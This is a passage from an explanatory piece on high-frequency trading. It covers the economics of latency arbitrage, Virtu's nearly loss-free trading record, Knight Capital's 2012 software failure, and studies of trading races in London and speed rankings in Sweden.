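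The model also leaves out anything that would make a firm prefer one role to the other. *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading* starts from the expectation that when stale quotes become more common, fast firms will snipe more and post fewer quotes of their own, because quoting becomes riskier. In the model, the wider spread exactly compensates them for that risk. The firms also pay nothing for their speed. They share 3 a minute because there are always six of them, and other firms can't join or buy faster equipment to take a larger share.

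### Why surprises increase the prize

The condition for the spread also shows how the prize depends on the way prices move. When every jump has the same size, it gives

s/2 = r × J ÷ (a + r),

and the total prize is a times this. With three investors a minute, the results are:

| Jumps per minute | Size of each jump | Half the spread | Total prize per minute |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
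| 1 | 8 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

Doubling the size of the jumps doubles the prize. Doubling their frequency increases it by less, because the market maker widens the spread, which makes each snipe less profitable. In the model, investors will pay any spread. Real investors would trade less as the spread widened, so the prize would grow more slowly than in the table.

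Uneven jumps also help the snipers. Suppose half of the jumps have size 0.5 and the other half 7.5, so the average is still 4. The small jumps are harmless, but the large ones are worth enough to raise the prize from 3 to about 3.2. An option works the same way, because its holder can ignore small moves and profit from large ones. *Foreign Exchange Markets with Last Look* (2018) shows that a currency broker's expected loss to latency arbitrageurs equals the value of a strangle, an option that pays out if the price moves far enough in either direction. Like most options, a strangle is worth more when prices are more volatile. To break even, the broker widens the spread, so ordinary clients pay for the arbitrageurs' profits.

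Better forecasts would shrink the prize if everyone had them. If every firm knew that the signal was about to jump from 100 to 104, the market maker would move her quotes first, leaving no stale quotes to snipe. If she could anticipate half of the jumps in the first row of the table, one surprise would remain every two minutes, half the spread would fall to about 0.57, and the prize would fall to about 1.7. With perfect foresight, the prize would be zero. In the third step of the argument, a shared inability to forecast jumps leaves the advantage of speed intact. This model supports the stronger claim that the advantage wouldn't exist without that inability.

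The London data show the same pattern, though less dramatically. Over 43 trading days, differences in volatility accounted for 66% of the variation in daily race profits, and differences in trading volume for 81%. Volatile days are usually busy days, so the two are hard to separate. When Aquilina and colleagues used both, profits came to about 0.40 basis points of the value traded on a day when the index's volatility was 10%, and about 0.50 when it was 25%. In the model, if every jump were two and a half times as large, the prize would be too, but here profits grew by only a quarter relative to the value traded. One likely reason is that volatility also includes many moves too small to make a quote worth sniping.

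The same distinction weakens the link between the argument's first and second steps. Next month's price is as hard to forecast in a market that moves by 0.4 a hundred times a minute as in the one that jumps by 4 once a minute. In both, the moves are independent and equally likely to be up or down, and the variance per minute is 16 (100 × 0.4² and 1 × 4²). But in the market with smaller moves, half the spread is only about 0.39, and the prize is about 1.2 a minute instead of 3. If the moves became even smaller and more frequent with the same variance, the prize would shrink towards zero while the monthly forecast got no easier. Snipers earn more when news moves the price in large jumps and everyone can see at once what the news is worth.

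## How do millions of uncertain trades produce steady profits?

The incomes in the sniping model are averages. In any given minute a firm may win a race, lose one or see no jump at all. A good average therefore doesn't establish the second step of the argument, that fast firms' profits are steady. The best-known evidence for this comes from Virtu Financial, a New York market maker that published a record of its daily results in 2014, while planning to sell shares to the public.

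### One losing day in 1,278

According to the prospectus for that sale, Virtu Financial's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014), the firm lost money on only one of 1,278 trading days from January 2009 to February 2014. Yet in the first quarter of 2014, when it made about 3.2 million trades a day, about 49.6% of them were not profitable. That figure presumably includes trades that broke even, so the share that lost money may be smaller.

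Virtu measures its days by what it calls Adjusted Net Trading Income. This is its income from trading, minus net interest and dividends and minus the fees it pays to brokers, exchanges and clearing houses (which settle trades). For 2013, the calculation runs as follows:

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---:|
| Trading income | 623.7 |
| Net interest and dividends | −14.1 |
| Brokerage, exchange and clearing fees | −195.1 |
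| **Adjusted Net Trading Income** | **414.5** |
| Employees' pay | −78.4 |
| Communications and data processing | −64.7 |
| Other costs, less income from technology services | −83.8 |
| Income before tax | 187.6 |

A "winning" day is therefore one on which trading brought in more than its direct costs. The measure leaves out pay, data lines, equipment, offices, loan interest and tax, including much of what a firm spends on speed. Excluding tax, these omitted costs came to about $237 million in 2013, or $0.94 million per trading day. But Virtu earned less than $1 million on only 8 of the 247 days it charted for that year, so it would still have made money on about 97% of the charted days after all its costs.

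The prospectus includes a histogram that sorts the 1,278 days into columns about $250,000 wide. The tallest column, from $1.25 million to $1.5 million, contains 319 days, and about four fifths of all days fall between $1 million and $2 million. The histogram has a long tail on the right, with 15 days above $3 million, including two above $5 million. It stops abruptly on the left, where Virtu had no days between zero and $0.5 million and only one losing day, in 2012.

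### A small edge, repeated

Suppose a firm makes n trades a day. Each has an average gain of m and a standard deviation of d, and the result of one trade has no bearing on any other. The average gain for the day is then n × m. The variances of independent trades also add up, to n × d², so the standard deviation of the day's result is only √n × d. Dividing the first by the second gives

average day ÷ typical variation = √n × m ÷ d.

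Doubling the number of trades doubles the average gain but increases the variation by only 41%. When n is large, the day's total also follows a bell curve closely, whatever the individual trades look like. The chance of a losing day is therefore

Pr(loss) = Φ(−√n × m ÷ d),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x.

One loss in 1,278 days is a 0.078% chance of losing on any given day, which implies a ratio of about 3.16. The square root of 3.2 million trades is about 1,789, so the edge on each trade needs to be 3.16 ÷ 1,789, or about 0.0018 standard deviations. The table shows how a firm with that edge does as it makes more trades.

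| Trades per day | Average day ÷ typical variation | Chance of a losing day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.002 | 49.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 3.9% |
| 3,200,000 | 3.2 | 0.08% |

Someone with the same edge who traded once a day would need about 12,700 years to be as likely to make a profit as Virtu was in a single day. One loss is too few to estimate the ratio precisely. A firm with a true ratio anywhere from about 2.6 to 4.1 could plausibly have had one losing day in this period.

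The edge is also small in dollars. Virtu's Adjusted Net Trading Income averaged $1.645 million a day in 2013, or about 51 cents per trade at 3.2 million trades a day. The trade count is from early 2014 and may have been different in 2013.

When Virtu published the record, critics took it as a sign that high-speed traders had unfair advantages, according to Fortune's *High-speed trader Virtu Financial eyes $2.6 billion valuation in IPO* (2015). The arithmetic doesn't show whether they did, because a tiny edge could produce the same record whether it came from good service to investors, from sniping or from something worse.

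### Why Virtu should have had no losing days at all

The simple model fits the number of losses, but it implies that the result of a single trade typically varies by about $290. That figure follows from an average gain of 51 cents and an edge of 0.0018 standard deviations. Based on the earlier random-walk example, 200 shares bought at $106 and held for a minute typically change in value by only about $14. Virtu's trades in futures and currencies may be larger, but $290 is hard to believe as an average.

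The proportion of profitable trades supports the same conclusion. Suppose every trade either gains or loses the same amount, w. With 50.4% winners and 49.6% losers, the average gain is 0.008w and the standard deviation is almost exactly w. The ratio of average gain to standard deviation for a whole day would then be 1,789 × 0.008, or about 14, and the chance of a losing day would be about 1 in 10⁴⁶.

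The astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin analysed Virtu's prospectus in a five-page 2014 paper, *Insights Into High Frequency Trading From The Virtu Initial Public Offering*. A Climateer Invest blog post with the same title (2014) quotes the Wall Street Journal's headline about Virtu's losing day, "Odds Say It Shouldn't Have Happened at All". The headline gave the record as one loss in 1,238 days, before Virtu added the first 40 days of 2014 to the count. The puzzle was why a firm that made so many trades had ever lost money.

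The likeliest answer is that the trades aren't independent. If ρ is the average correlation between the results of two trades, the ratio becomes

√n × m ÷ (d × √[1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

An average correlation of just 0.000006 between trades would reduce the ratio of average daily profit to its standard deviation from 14 to 3.2. The real correlation can't be inferred from this ratio alone, because a few unusually large losses would also lower it. Still, steady profits depend heavily on keeping trades unrelated. If the correlation were 0.01, the ratio could never exceed 0.08, however many trades the firm made, and the firm would lose money on about 47% of days.

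A bell curve also fits the results poorly. Taking the midpoint of each column in the histogram gives an average day of about $1.54 million and a standard deviation of about $0.50 million. Their ratio is 3.1, very close to the 3.2 implied by the single loss, but the agreement is mostly a coincidence. A bell curve with those values would put about 23 days between zero and $0.5 million, where Virtu had none, and only about two above $3 million, where it had 15. Pooling several years also makes the results look more variable than they were within a year. For 2013 alone the ratio was about 4, which on a bell curve would mean one losing day in roughly 140 years. The 2012 loss therefore looks more like the result of something unusual that day than the low end of Virtu's ordinary results.

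Virtu's daily results varied mainly in how much it gained. In Virtu Financial's *Q4 2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2016), chief executive Douglas Cifu called market volumes the main driver of the firm's revenue. Virtu earned an average of $1.987 million a day in 2015, but only $1.685 million a day in the quieter final quarter. A busy day increases income from thousands of securities at once, so their results are correlated. This kind of correlation stretches the histogram to the right without producing many losses.

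### Hedging, holding times and many markets

Correlation is more dangerous when it comes from the direction of prices. Suppose Virtu had held $130 million of shares for a full day without a hedge. At a typical daily move of 1.26%, it would have gained or lost about $1.64 million, as much as it earned on an average day in 2013. Holding such a position every day would have made Virtu lose money about one day in six, instead of almost never.

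Virtu Financial's *Form 10-K* for 2016, its annual report to the regulator, sets out three ways in which the firm avoids such positions:

- In the simplest, it earns the spread on a single security by selling on what it has bought.
- It can also hedge with a close substitute, as Alice might sell an S&P 500 future after buying shares in the fund.
- For a fund that holds many shares, it can trade the fund and hedge with a basket of the shares inside it.

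Each method removes most of the effect of market movements and leaves the firm with a small gain from the spread or from the difference between two prices. Virtu also states in its prospectus that it does not speculate or engage in "predictive, momentum and signal trading". That may be true of its positions, but Virtu could still use forecasts of the next few seconds to decide where to put its quotes.

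Shorter holding times also make profits steadier. Suppose a market maker always holds a position of the same size, and each new position is as likely to profit from a price rise as from a fall. If she halves the time she holds each position, she makes twice as many trades and earns twice as many spreads. Her total exposure to price changes over the day stays the same because she is still always holding a position, so her average income doubles relative to its variation from price changes. Speed contributes directly to this steadiness because a faster firm can replace or hedge a position sooner, though it still needs enough investors to trade with.

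Diversification helps even a firm that gains nothing from speed. In 2013, shares in the Americas provided 27% of Virtu's Adjusted Net Trading Income, commodities 23% and currencies 20%. Most of the rest came from shares elsewhere and a mix of options, bonds and other securities. If a firm had six independent businesses of equal size, and each lost money on one day in ten, the six together would lose money on about one day in 1,200. Virtu's businesses aren't independent, but according to the prospectus, individual strategies often lose money over a day or longer while the firm as a whole does not. In the last quarter of 2015, for example, Virtu's income from commodities fell by 21%, even though trading in crude oil and natural gas had risen slightly across the industry, but the firm still made money in commodities and overall. Cifu blamed the fall on the type of volatility in crude oil, which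 was hard for Virtu's programs to handle.

Virtu also gives up some profit and speed to keep its results steady. Its risk system freezes any strategy whose revenue moves outside preset limits and alerts staff. Virtu Financial's *Form 10-K* for 2025 acknowledges that the firm's risk controls can add latency and prevent it from earning outsized returns in very volatile markets.

Virtu's record is good evidence that a firm can profit steadily without knowing where prices are going, but weaker evidence that speed is the reason. A slower firm with the same hedges and spread of businesses might also have few losing days, while earning less. Virtu is also only one firm, and it published its record in a document meant to persuade people to buy its shares. Firms that fail rarely get far enough to sell shares, and those that survive differ greatly.

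### Virtu's later results

The run continued for at least the rest of 2014. Mark Melin reported in *The Secret Success Sauce Inside Virtu Financial's S-1 Filing* that when Virtu revived its share sale in 2015, it still had only one losing day in 1,485 trading days. That total is 247 days more than the count to the end of 2013, or about a year of full trading days.

Virtu's latest results are consistent with the old pattern but don't confirm it. The company's 2025 filing still describes its Adjusted Net Trading Income as "consistently positive", but the sections on its business and risk management don't give the number of losing days. Virtu Financial's *2025 Annual Report* puts Adjusted Net Trading Income at $2,145 million, or $8.6 million a day. This is about five times the daily figure for 2013, but the firm has changed since then. AlphaStreet's *Virtu Financial VIRT Earnings Deep Dive*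 gives a daily average of $9.7 million for the last quarter of 2025, up from $7.4 million in the previous quarter and $7.3 million a year earlier. About $2 million of the $9.7 million came from execution services, where Virtu mostly earns commissions by trading for clients.

Quarterly averages like these are weak evidence of how steady profits are from day to day. A firm whose average daily profit only equaled its standard deviation would lose money on about one day in six. Over a quarter of 63 independent days, its expected profit would be √63, or about 8, times the standard deviation for the quarter, so a losing quarter would be practically impossible. Virtu's daily results could therefore have become much less steady since 2014 without these figures showing it.

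### Four million trades in 45 minutes

Over many trades, a small average loss is as reliable as a small average gain. If Virtu's edge had been −0.0018 standard deviations per trade, it would have expected to lose money on 1,277 of the 1,278 days. If a faulty program repeats one expensive mistake, the trades are no longer independent.

This happened to Knight Capital, a broker and market maker in New Jersey, on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight was installing new software on the eight servers of its order router, the system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched that program on.

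The old program originally stopped sending orders once a customer had all the shares requested. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted those shares to another part of the software and didn't retest the old program. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, the program started up and kept trading long after it had filled them.

Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led Knight to make more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. That was roughly 1,500 trades a second, and more trades than Virtu made in a full day. Knight was left owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. It lost over $460 million, about as much as Virtu made in 280 average days in 2013. The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, and it later paid a $12 million fine, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive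 trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight's position was fairly balanced between shares it owned and shares it owed, so a general rise or fall in the market would have had a limited effect. But Knight's own orders had moved the prices. In 37 of the companies, those orders made up more than half of all trading, and the share price moved by more than 10%. Diversification didn't help either, because the same error caused every trade.

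People were too slow to contain the damage. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control stopped trading when the account exceeded it. In one attempted fix, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too. The SEC concluded that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

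Knight's router handled customers' orders, so this wasn't high-frequency trading in the strict sense. But any firm that trades automatically at this rate faces a similar danger, and Virtu's five-year record is too short to show how large it is. The histogram doesn't give the size of the loss in 2012, but Virtu's income of $366 million that year rules out one on Knight's scale. If a firm sees no such disaster in 1,278 days, it can be 95% confident only that the chance of one is below about 3 ÷ 1,278, or 0.23% a day. At that upper limit, losses of $460 million would cost an average of $1.08 million a day, about two thirds of what Virtu earned per day in 2013. Virtu's automatic freezes probably make its real risk much smaller.

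## How large are the gains from speed, and does speed cause them?

Virtu's accounts don't show how much of its income came from speed, and economists also had trouble measuring the gains from speed. Budish and colleagues valued one trade, between ES and SPY, at about $75 million a year. Another study estimated that stale prices in Britain's dark pools, trading venues that don't display quotes, were worth about £4.2 million a year. But nobody knew how many other trades like these existed, so economists couldn't scale the figures up to a total. Other researchers counted the moments when an American share had different prices on different exchanges, but couldn't tell which gaps a trader could have exploited.

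Both sides of the public debate could therefore claim almost anything. In 2014 the writer Michael Lewis called the market rigged. Two years later Bill Harts, who ran a lobby group for high-frequency traders, replied that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth". Aquilina and colleagues quote both statements at the start of their study of trading in London.

### Finding the losers

The market data that researchers usually use omit failed attempts to trade, because those messages don't change the order book. When Carol buys Alice's 500 shares, the exchange publishes the trade, but the record looks the same whether Carol was the only one who wanted the shares or beat nine rivals by a few microseconds.

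The failed messages leave an electronic record, and Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain all the messages sent to and from the London Stock Exchange. They covered shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest British companies, for nine weeks from August to October 2015. After dropping one day because its records were damaged, Aquilina and colleagues had about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days. A single clock timestamped each message as it reached the outer edge of the exchange's system, after which the sender could not speed it up.

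They searched the messages for races. A race had to involve at least two participants going after the same quote, at least one of them by trying to trade, with at least one succeeding and another failing. The participants also had to act at the same time, which is harder to define because no two messages arrive simultaneously if the clock is precise enough.

The researchers solved this by asking whether the second trader could have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest firms needed at least another 29 microseconds to respond. If Dan's order arrives 100 microseconds after Carol's, he can't have known about hers, so both must have been responding to something else. The window for a race therefore varied with the exchange's delay. It averaged about 200 microseconds, and the researchers capped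 it at 500.

Coincidence in busy markets explains very few of the races. If relevant messages had arrived at random, an average share in the FTSE 100 (the 100 largest companies) would have had two on the same side of the order book within 500 microseconds only about 3.6 times a day. The researchers found 537 races a day for such a share, or about one a minute. They found 229 a day with three or more participants, while chance would have produced almost none.

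Most races also seem to start with news from outside the share's own order book. In about 86% of them, the best price on the side traders were racing for hadn't changed in the 100 microseconds before the race.

Shares in the 250 smaller companies averaged 70 races a day, and a quarter of these shares had hardly any. The first loser in a race was typically 46 microseconds behind the winner, though margins of 5 to 10 microseconds were the most common. Races in an average FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of the value traded.

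### What a race is worth

Aquilina and colleagues valued each race by comparing the price that the winner paid or received with the mid price ten seconds later. The delay is necessary because a successful snipe usually looks like a loss at first. If the bid is 10 and the ask is 12, a sniper who buys at 12 holds a share with a mid price of 11 until other traders update their quotes. For FTSE 100 shares, the average gain was 0.08 ticks after a millisecond, 0.39 ticks after a second and 0.48 ticks after ten seconds, and barely grew after that.

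That half a tick came to £1.95 for the average race. One race in ten was worth about £8 or more, but the median gain was zero. Across all 350 companies, the winner showed a loss after one second in 22% of races and after ten seconds in 29%.

Some of these losses are bad luck, because new information can move the price back within ten seconds. But in 8% of races the winner's position showed a loss for the whole ten seconds. Misidentified races don't explain all the losses either, because 11% of races showed a loss after a second even when five or more participants had raced within 50 microseconds. Real racers, unlike the firms in the sniping model, must sometimes act on signals that are only probably right, so winning depends on a little forecasting as well as speed.

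As with Virtu's trades, the large number of races makes up for the uncertainty of each one. The standard deviation of the gain from a single FTSE 100 race was £17.87, about nine times the average gain, but there were about 54,000 such races a day. The average daily total was 3.2 times its standard deviation, close to Virtu's ratio. The ratio would have been about 25 if the races' results had been independent, but it was lower because some days had many more races than others. The racers' combined gains, before equipment costs, averaged £106,000 a day and never fell below £63,000.

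Dividing race profits by the value of all trading gives a cost of 0.42 basis points, or £42 for every £1 million traded. Races made up 21.5% of trading in the full sample, and dividing by the value of the other trades alone gives 0.53 basis points. Market makers' losses provide a rough check. After ten seconds, they were down 1.83 basis points on trades in races and up 0.24 on other trades. Multiplying the 1.83 by races' 21.5% share of trading gives 0.39, close to the 0.42 found by adding up race profits.

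### Who wins, and from whom

Six firms won 82% of the races in FTSE 100 shares, and in about 85% of races one of the same six sent the first message to fail. The firm with the most wins won 21% of races and was the first loser in 18%. The firm with the second most wins won 18% and was the first loser in 27%. Around that time, the head of an American trading firm told one of the researchers that seven firms were in the "lead lap" in the United States.

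Four of the top six firms were mainly snipers. By value, they took 57% of the trades in races and had posted only 11% of the quotes that racers hit. The other two took 22% and had posted 31%. Everyone outside the top six took about 20% and had posted 58%. Trades in which one of the four snipers hit a quote from outside the top six made up 34% of the value, the largest share of any kind of race trade.

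Fast firms also snipe each other. Trades in which one top-six firm hit another's quote made up about 32% of the value. A fast firm whose quote was hit lost 1.70 basis points after ten seconds, almost as much as the 1.93 lost by other firms. Speed helps a market maker escape sniping more often, but it does little to reduce her loss once someone hits her quote.

These numbers alone don't show that speed causes firms to win. Aquilina and colleagues identified the top six firms by counting their wins and didn't measure their speed separately. It would be circular to infer from the wins that these firms were fast, then use their speed to explain the wins.

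### How long is "the same time"?

The estimate of the cost depends heavily on the window. The researchers repeated the analysis with fixed windows from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds.

| Longest gap allowed | Races a day per FTSE 100 share | Share of all trading | Cost, in basis points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 100 microseconds | 389 | 13% | 0.26 |
| 200 microseconds | 522 | 19% | 0.35 |
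| Variable (the main method) | 537 | 21% | 0.42 |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 |
| 1 millisecond | 768 | 40% | 0.68 |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 |

The average gain per share stays between 0.51 and 0.55 ticks throughout, but the number of trades that count as part of a race changes.

Both ends of the table can reasonably be defended. A short window leaves out firms racing with slightly worse equipment, while in a long one the second trader may have been responding to the first, or to different news. The researchers set the upper limit at 3 milliseconds after talking to people in the industry, who thought it would catch most races between firms of different speeds. But even that could be too short when the news comes from Chicago, because some firms' links are several milliseconds slower than others'.

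Stricter rules about who must take part in a race also lower the estimate. Requiring at least three participants removes almost 60% of the races, but the remaining ones are worth more, so the cost falls only to 0.29 basis points. Requiring at least one attempt to cancel lowers the cost to about 30% of the original.

Whatever window the researchers choose, their method misses the wins of a firm that is far ahead of everyone else. Suppose Carol is so far ahead that, by the time the other snipers notice the news, they can see that Alice's shares are gone. They send nothing, so no message fails and the researchers find no race. The method measures contests between firms of similar speed, so a person watching a screen would almost never show up as a loser.

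### From London to the world

Races on the London Stock Exchange were worth about £132,000 on an average day. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races across the whole British market, including other exchanges that trade British shares, were worth about £60 million a year. The estimate is roughly £30 million with the shortest window and roughly £100 million with the longest.

The worldwide figure requires a much larger extrapolation. The researchers multiplied the value of share trading reported by the world's exchanges by London's 0.42 basis points, which gives $4.8 billion for 2018. Also adjusting for each market's volatility gives $4.7 billion. Varying the time window used to identify races gives estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, but this range reflects only uncertainty about what counts as a race and still assumes that London's rate applies everywhere.

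The London rate may well be wrong for other markets. It may be too low for the United States, where 16 exchanges trade the same shares, so a price change on one can leave stale quotes on the other 15. Three American exchange groups account for 58% of the worldwide total. But some exchanges include their opening and closing auctions in the volume they report, which inflates the total because these auctions don't reward speed in the same way. The data also leave out electronic trading away from exchanges, and the estimate excludes futures, government bonds, currencies and options. Excluding futures could matter a lot, since one side of the ES–SPY trade is a future.

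The estimates for 2020 are higher, at $6.5 billion to $7.0 billion, because trading and volatility surged during the pandemic. But they apply the 2015 rate to 2020's markets, so they can't show whether races had become more or less profitable since 2015. Measuring that would require new message data, which most regulators weren't collecting when the study appeared.

Latency arbitrage is clearly widespread. Even with a window of 50 microseconds, the average large-company share had almost 300 races a day, and they made up a tenth of trading. Budish was not neutral, since he had argued for frequent batch auctions for years, but readers who distrust the main definition of a race can choose a stricter one and still find many races. The part of the industry's claim that still stands concerns the size of the effect. The researchers accept that half a basis point is too little for ordinary households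 to worry about, though they also estimate that trading would be 17% cheaper in a market without latency arbitrage.

### Do faster firms earn more?

To find out whether speed explains success, researchers need to measure a firm's speed separately from what it earns from trading. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) does this with records from the Swedish regulator. The records identify the buyer and seller in every trade in 25 large Swedish companies' shares from 2010 to 2014, on all trading venues. The paper covers 16 firms that described themselves as high-frequency traders and traded enough to analyse.

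They measured each firm's speed by finding cases where someone traded against one of its standing quotes and the firm then traded in the same stock with an aggressive order of its own. They recorded the time between the two trades and took the 0.1th percentile of these times as the firm's latency for the month. The measure is imperfect because the second trade might be unrelated to the first, and some firms rarely trade this way. But it doesn't depend on whether the firm made money.

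The quickest tenth of the firms had average latencies of about 42 microseconds or less, while the slowest tenth took half a second or more, which is longer than a person takes to react to a simple signal. Only about half of the firms reacted at close to the fastest speeds. The others may have been using their computers to analyse information instead.

Their results differed just as much. The median firm took in 6,990 kronor a day from these shares, or about $900 at the exchange rate of late 2014. Each firm in the top tenth took in at least 61,354 kronor a day. About a quarter of the firms lost money on their trading before costs.

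The researchers also calculated each firm's Sharpe ratio, which is its average daily return (above the interest on safe assets) divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns. Multiplying by √252 converts this to an annual ratio. The median annual ratio was 1.61 and the 90th percentile was 11.1, equivalent to daily ratios of 0.10 and 0.70. If daily returns followed a bell curve, the median firm would lose money on 46% of days and the 90th-percentile firm on 24%. Virtu's daily ratio of 3.1 would be about 49 on an annual basis.

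The comparison is unfair to the Swedish sample because the sample covers only 25 shares and leaves out futures and options, so a firm that had hedged a position elsewhere could appear to have lost money. Even so, the argument's second step is too simple if it means that every high-frequency trader earns steady profits. Some do extremely well, but the typical firm in this sample had quite ordinary results.

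Relative latency explains much of the difference. Baron and colleagues compared the firms month by month, allowing for how long they held positions, how large those positions became and how often they traded aggressively. Their estimates for otherwise similar firms are as follows:

| | Outside the five fastest | Second to fifth | Fastest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue per day, in kronor | 10,900 | 26,300 | 51,000 |
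| Value traded per day, in millions of kronor | 198 | 399 | 680 |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.3 | 7.9 | 12.1 |

The fastest firm's estimated advantage over the next four is 24,639 kronor a day, but the standard error is 12,249, so the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to twice that.

Speed in microseconds seemed to matter a great deal until the researchers took rank into account. A one-standard-deviation improvement in latency (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with an extra 14,020 kronor a day before controlling for the firm's rank, and 1,063 after. The second estimate had a standard error of 6,358, so the effect could easily be zero. The fastest firm's latency fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, so a firm that led in 2010 and never upgraded would have had about six times the leader's latency by then.

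The statistics can't separate rank from speed completely. There are only 16 firms, and the top-ranked ones also have the lowest latencies. If revenue rose very steeply as latency fell below, say, 100 microseconds, rank could seem to matter even if rivals' speeds made no difference. A second measure, a count of how often a firm was first to post a quote at a newly empty price, also supports rank as the explanation. With a third, based on a firm's average reaction time within a millisecond, the fastest firm no longer has a clear advantage over the rest of the top five.

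The fast firms earned more mainly because they traded more. The fastest firm earned almost five times as much revenue as firms outside the top five and traded more than three times as much. Estimates of revenue per krona traded are too imprecise to show whether its trades were also better.

The five fastest firms used their speed both for sniping and for protecting their own quotes. In the ten seconds after an aggressive trade, the price moved about 4 basis points in a slower firm's favour, and 0.65 basis points more than that in a top-five firm's favour. When other traders hit their quotes, slower firms roughly broke even, while the top five kept 0.48 basis points more of the spread. After a large move in Swedish index futures, the top five were more likely than slower firms to trade shares in the same direction, and less likely to be on the losing side of such a trade.

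### A prize is not an income

The Swedish and London figures seem to contradict each other, because latency arbitrage alone appears to bring in more in London, relative to trading, than the Swedish firms' entire revenue. Baron and colleagues divided the total revenue of their 16 firms in Sweden by the value that everyone else traded, and the half-yearly averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 basis points. In London, latency arbitrage cost 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside races.

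Much of the answer is probably that the London study adds up all prizes, including those that fast firms win from each other. If one fast firm snipes £2 from another, the study counts a £2 prize, but the two firms together are no richer. In London, the top six firms taking from outsiders accounted for 48% of the value traded in races, and outsiders taking from the top six accounted for 11%, a difference of 37 percentage points. If every pound traded in a race was equally profitable, the top six's net gain from everyone else was 37% of 0.42 basis points, or about 0.16 basis points of all trading, which is well within the Swedish range.

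The studies also cover different countries and years. The Swedish one values leftover positions at the end of the day instead of after ten seconds, and it subtracts the losses of firms that traded badly. The $5 billion is the value of everything high-frequency traders race for, including what they take from each other, so it does not measure what they earn from the public.

### Luck, skill and experience

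The link between rank and revenue could still have a cause other than speed. Luck is the easiest to rule out, because lucky firms wouldn't keep winning. To test this, Baron and colleagues measured each firm's monthly results in standard deviations from the average firm. A firm one standard deviation above average in revenue was typically still 0.63 above it the next month. For the Sharpe ratio, the figure was 0.76. Actively managed mutual funds generally show little such persistence.

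Revenue also stayed concentrated in a few firms. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the firms' squared shares of the total. Four equal firms would score 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and three would score 0.33. The half-yearly averages for revenue lay between 0.28 and 0.35, so revenue was about as concentrated as if three or four equal firms had earned all of it.

In its first month of trading a share, a firm took in about 1,900 kronor a day less from it than established firms did, and in the second month about 3,050 less. The average firm's revenue is only about 700 kronor a day for each of the 25 shares, so many newcomers must have been trading at a loss. They were also more likely to give up, and they were very slow by the standards of high-frequency trading. Their latencies were 44 milliseconds longer than those of established firms in the first month and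 135 milliseconds longer in the second.

We would expect all of this if speed were decisive, but we would expect much the same if the best firms had better programmers, who wrote faster code and also found better trades. Profits may also explain some of the speed, because successful firms can afford faster equipment. Separating these explanations requires a change in speed that is unrelated to a firm's other qualities.

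### Upgrades and rain

The Stockholm exchange offered faster colocation on 14 March 2011 and again on 17 September 2012. Firms could choose whether to buy it, so some moved up the speed ranking and others moved down. Baron and colleagues compared the firms' trading in the last full month before each upgrade with their trading in the second full month after it.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
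| Revenue per day, firms that rose in rank (kronor) | 9,537 | 52,770 | +43,233 |
| Revenue per day, firms that fell in rank (kronor) | 31,557 | 32,811 | +1,255 |
| Sharpe ratio, firms that rose | 1.47 | 1.68 | +0.20 |
| Sharpe ratio, firms that fell | 5.50 | 4.70 | −0.81 |

The firms that rose gained about 42,000 kronor a day more than the firms that fell. This difference is based on only seven observations, three of firms that rose and four of firms that fell, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

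The evidence may be weaker than the table suggests. The reported standard error for the 42,000-kronor difference is 6,533, but the standard error for the first group's gain alone is 14,841. Combining the two groups' errors in the usual way gives about 15,000, and with so few firms, a difference of 42,000 could then be due to chance. The firms that rose had also started with much lower revenue, and firms tend to do better after a bad month whatever equipment they buy. Firms also chose whether to upgrade, so a firm that bought the faster connection may have been improving its programs at the same time.

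Weather provides a better experiment because traders don't control it. Microwave towers carry prices between Chicago and the New York area faster than cables can, but heavy rain disrupts the signal. During these disruptions, the firms that use the towers lose their speed advantage, while the skill of their programmers stays the same. In *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) found that when the microwave links failed, market makers lost less to adverse selection and trading became cheaper.

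This is stronger evidence of cause, because there is no obvious way for rain along the route to change spreads in New York except through the links. But it measures the effect on market makers rather than on the fast firms trading against them. In the sniping model a market maker's loss is a sniper's gain, so smaller losses for market makers suggest that the fast firms were earning less. Spreads alone don't show how much their profits fell, or at which firms.

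*Trading Fast and Slow* (Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues, 2015), another study of the 2012 upgrade in Stockholm, found that extra speed can help other traders too. It reports that only about half of the eligible firms bought the faster connection straight away, and that the buyers were mainly market makers. They used it to avoid trading at stale quotes and to keep offering good prices even when they already held a lot of shares. Trading became cheaper across the market, including for firms that hadn't colocated.

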